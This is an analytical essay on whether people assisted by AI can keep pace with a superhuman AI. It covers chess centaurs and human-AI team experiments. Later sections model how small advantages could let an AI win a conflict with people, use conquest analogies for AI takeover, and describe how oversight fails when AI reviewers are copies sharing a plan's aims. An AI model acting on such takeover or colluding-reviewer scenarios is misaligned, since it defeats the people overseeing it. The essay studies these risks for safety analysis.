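Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who use AI tools. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that risk depends on power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They attribute the difference to knowledge and tools,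 and they count AI as one of those tools.

They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They hope to stop capable systems from acquiring power of their own. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect that to fail, so they concentrate on giving the systems good goals.

The argument that people with AI tools would keep up is partly true by definition. If we compare the AI with a person who is using it, every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person. The two together can always match the AI alone by doing whatever it recommends. The comparison is therefore informative only if we know what the person adds.

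### Testing whether people still add anything

Genewein and colleagues call the human standard a "moving target" because better tools keep making people more capable. They considered but set aside a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the result.

This works well as a test, whatever its faults as a definition. Let $V$ be the quality of the result that people (H), an AI (A) or both together achieve. Two differences matter:

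$$V_{H+A}-V_H \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{H+A}-V_A$$

People using AI can be compared with people working alone, which shows what people gain from AI, or with AI working alone, which shows what the AI gains from having people involved. People are obsolete at a task, in DeepMind's sense, once the second gain is about zero, and it can be negative if people overrule good advice. Most evidence that AI tools are useful measures only the first gain, but Narayanan and Kapoor's case for assisted people staying ahead of AI working alone requires the second to stay positive.

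### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. He drew the first match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov. From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first large one against a field that included grandmasters. People often cited their victory as proof that a person with good tools could beat both the best players and the best machines.

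The teams' lead over computers may have been smaller than this suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by programs playing alone. He used a later program to evaluate the moves. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves this program rated best, 85 were by freestyle teams. But when he ranked performances by the average size of their mistakes, the teams did slightly worse than the programs.

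People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, explains how in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game, the programs of the time favoured a line that won a pawn but led to an endgame certain to be drawn. Edwards chose a different endgame, which he could win, but only through a plan too long for the programs to calculate.

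Programs that use neural networks have nearly ended this. In the championship final, Edwards spent 37 moves getting an opponent to advance one pawn. He then realised that the rest of his plan would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

The next final was even closer. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, and the other ten were wins only because the opponent had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten players shared the title.

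These finals put assisted humans against one another, so they don't directly measure what a person adds to a program. We would also expect draws if both sides played almost perfectly, since chess is probably a draw with best play. Once a machine is close to the limit of a task, nobody can add much. A freestyle tournament in 2017 is more direct evidence. A program playing alone finished first, and the best human-computer team came third.

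For a time, people still helped in chess by deciding which program to trust when two recommended different moves. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program now makes that choice.

People using chess computers could still improve on the computers' play for perhaps fifteen or twenty years after a computer beat the world champion. The period could be much shorter for a general AI. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would make most arguments about what AI can't do obsolete. But chess is an unfavourable case for people, because everything relevant is on the board. In other work, people may have information the AI lacks, such as something an engineer knows about an engine that isn't recorded in any file.

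### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many different tasks, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Both figures are Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

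The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One group of researchers had used the same design for two quite different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
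| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and that people keep any answer on which both agree. The person then matters only when exactly one of them is right. If people are right with probability $a_H$ and the AI with probability $a_A$, the AI is the one that is right in this share of those cases:

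$$\frac{a_A(1-a_H)}{a_A(1-a_H)+a_H(1-a_A)}$$

To improve on the AI, a person has to pick the right answer more often than that. For the hotel reviews, the share is 69%, and the results imply that people picked correctly about 60% of the time, which is better than chance but worse than always trusting the AI. For the birds, they picked correctly about 86% of the time.

The standard rises quickly as AI improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the person 81%, the person would have to settle about 96% of these cases correctly to avoid making the team less accurate than the AI alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a fuller model that also accounts for errors the person and the AI share and for how well each one's confidence predicts accuracy.

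*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that most of these experiments used older systems that sort things into categories, so the results may not apply to work with current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), with AI agents doing nearly all the searching and data extraction. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it, but only about 36% of results from the stronger of the two working alone.

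The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 is too small to show that the combinations have become worse. Both figures also make people look slightly worse than they should, because researchers pick whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, after seeing the results, while a firm would have to guess in advance. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included an AI working alone, so most researchers have still not tested whether the person was needed.

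One encouraging result from 2024 looks weaker in the new data. The earlier experiments found a clear benefit from combining people and AI when the people were better than the AI. In the newer experiments, people gained a lot from AI when the AI was better, but not when the people were better. The gains were larger when people and AI did different parts of the task, which very few of the earlier experiments had tried. However, the researchers treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis, since the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways too.

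In medicine, for example, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult diagnostic cases to 50 American doctors in a 2024 study. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use GPT-4 gained almost nothing from access to a more accurate tool, though they were new to working this way and training might have helped.

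### Information or delay

A person who is worse than an AI at a task can still improve the result by knowing something different. Suppose that an engineer and an AI each estimate how long a turbine blade will last, and that both are right on average. Their typical errors are $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_A$, and the errors have correlation $\rho$. Giving the engineer's estimate some positive weight in an average improves on the AI's estimate only if

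$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_H}$$

If the engineer's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, the engineer's estimate is worth including only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. If the errors are independent and the two estimates are given the best possible weights, including it would reduce the variance of the error by 20%. If the engineer's errors are instead ten times as large, the reduction with independent errors is at most 1%, which might not be worth the engineer's time.

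An engineer who knew that someone had dropped the crate of blades would be much more useful. The AI could not have worked that out from the design, however well it reasoned. But it could ask the engineer, who would then be supplying information rather than helping to make the decision. The AI would also have less to ask about as firms install more sensors and cameras.

People may be able to contribute longest by specifying what they want. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that specifying the product is a large part of software development, as anyone who has outsourced it knows. They expect specification to become a larger part of human jobs. This may keep people useful at a company that sells engines to other people, but it wouldn't protect them against an AI with its own aims, which wouldn't need anyone to tell it what to pursue.

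In other work, a person may add only delay. Suppose an AI makes a decision every six seconds and a person needs five minutes to review one. Reviewing just one decision in fifty would double the time the work takes. That delay hardly matters if the next step is a thousand-hour engine test, but if the AI is defending a computer network against another AI, it could let the attacker succeed.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want people to approve every action an AI takes, because they expect that the reviewer would either approve actions without checking them or lose to a less careful competitor. Where a task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they think people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. This works for a reactor because engineers can describe in advance what the tool should do, but an intelligent opponent would look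 for situations the engineers had not foreseen. Speed also mattered in the persuasion experiments, so its advantage isn't limited to controlling machines.

### How large a lead has to be

An AI could win a conflict with people even if they were still capable. On a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that small intellectual advantages can become large practical ones, because advantages compound.

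A simple gambling model shows how this could happen. Suppose that an AI controls $a$ units of resources and its opponents control $b$. They fight repeatedly over one unit at a time until one side has everything, and the AI wins each round with probability $p$. If $p$ is not exactly one half, its chance of taking everything is

$$\frac{1-r^{a}}{1-r^{a+b}},\qquad r=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the AI starts with 5 of the 100 units and has no advantage, its chance of winning overall equals its share of the resources, 5%. That chance rises to 33% if it wins 52% of the rounds, and to 87% if it wins 60%. So a side that starts far weaker can become the favourite with a fairly modest advantage.

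The model's result depends on there being many small rounds. If the AI started with 1 unit out of 20 instead, the same 5% share, a 52% chance of winning each round would give it only about a 10% chance of winning overall. The opponents are also unusually passive, since they never unite, stop playing, switch off the AI's computers or learn from their defeats.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish conquest of the Americas as an example. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ships.

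Historians usually give two other causes at least as much weight. Smallpox, to which the Aztecs had no immunity, reached the city in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the ruler Cuitláhuac. The Spaniards also had tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Earlier in 1520, before the epidemic struck the city, the Aztecs had driven Cortés out and killed hundreds of his men.

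The disease was luck, so to the extent that it explains the conquest, the conquest is weak evidence about the value of better planning or technology. The alliances are harder to interpret. Cortés could not have won without them, but recruiting an enemy's enemies is a skill that a superhuman AI might also have. Like Cortés, it would need to find people with a reason to help.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay on conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover adds the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, whose small Portuguese forces captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz in the early sixteenth century without comparable help from disease. His conquests are a better example of a small force winning through technology and strategy, although the Portuguese took ports rather than large inland empires, and they had local help too.

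All these conquerors brought technology that their opponents lacked, which is different from being better at thinking. Generations of people across Europe and Asia had developed the steel, guns and ships. Their conquests therefore fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power comes from technology, but they also show how dangerous it can be to face someone with more of it.

A closer parallel to assisted humans may be the Mapuche of southern Chile, who acquired horses from the Spaniards and became skilled at fighting on horseback. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553, and much of their territory remained independent until the nineteenth century. The Mapuche had decades to learn, while the Aztecs had two years. In the gambling model, an opponent who copied everything the AI did well would reduce the AI's chance of winning each round to one half. People with AI tools might copy an AI's methods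 in days, if they could see and understand them.

### Clever people and powerful people

Sceptics also point out that the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence to someone as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised he had more or less defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

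Stalin needed physicists to build an atomic bomb, so comparing individuals understates how much power depends on thought. But the physicists were cleverer than Stalin and still worked for him. Power among people also depends on loyalty, legal authority and control of armed men, none of which comes automatically with better reasoning.

The usual reply is that people differ too little in intelligence to settle the question. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that some human groups came to dominate others without differing much in brain size or structure. Statisticians call a similar problem restriction of range. If intelligence and power were correlated at 0.8 across a very varied population of minds, the correlation would be about 0.32 in a group with only a quarter of that spread in intelligence, provided the relationship was otherwise the same. So even if power depends only weakly on intelligence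 among people, intelligence could still make a large difference to power between people and AI.

This reply answers an objection but doesn't supply much positive evidence, because nobody has observed the wider population. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence is as valuable as people assume. He notes that horseshoe crabs have survived about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Their survival is a poor guide to a conflict lasting a few years, since horseshoe crabs do not control anything. Klotz accepts that human groups with better technology tend to prevail over others, but over decades to centuries. If an AI needed that long, its opponents would have plenty of time to catch up.

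### Relying on the system under review

People with AI tools can keep up with a superhuman AI only if they can rely on those tools. The best tools might come from the same few developers as the AI that people were trying to control, and might even be copies of it. If that AI turned against its users, they would lose their assistance when they needed it. The relevant capability gap would then be between the AI and people using only tools they had independent reasons to trust.

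Copies can also make oversight look stronger than it is. Suppose one AI reviewer catches 90% of harmful plans. Adding a second, equally skilled reviewer would reduce the share that gets through from 10% to 1% if its errors were independent of the first's, but would leave it at 10% if it were a copy with exactly the same blind spots. If the copies shared the aims of the AI that wrote a plan, they might approve it even after noticing the harm.

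Narayanan and Kapoor mention having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. This avoids relying on the most capable system to check its own work, but the overseer may not be capable enough to assess what it is reviewing. In the hotel-review experiment, people who were worse than the AI at the task were also poor at telling when it was wrong, even with no deception by the AI. Their essay leaves out military AI, where an opponent would have the strongest reason to exploit this weakness in oversight.

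People may also lose the skills they need to check an AI's work. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. After they had become used to AI, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes could explain some of the fall. But an engine maker that wants its engineers to be able to check an AI's turbine designs might have to keep them designing some turbines without it.
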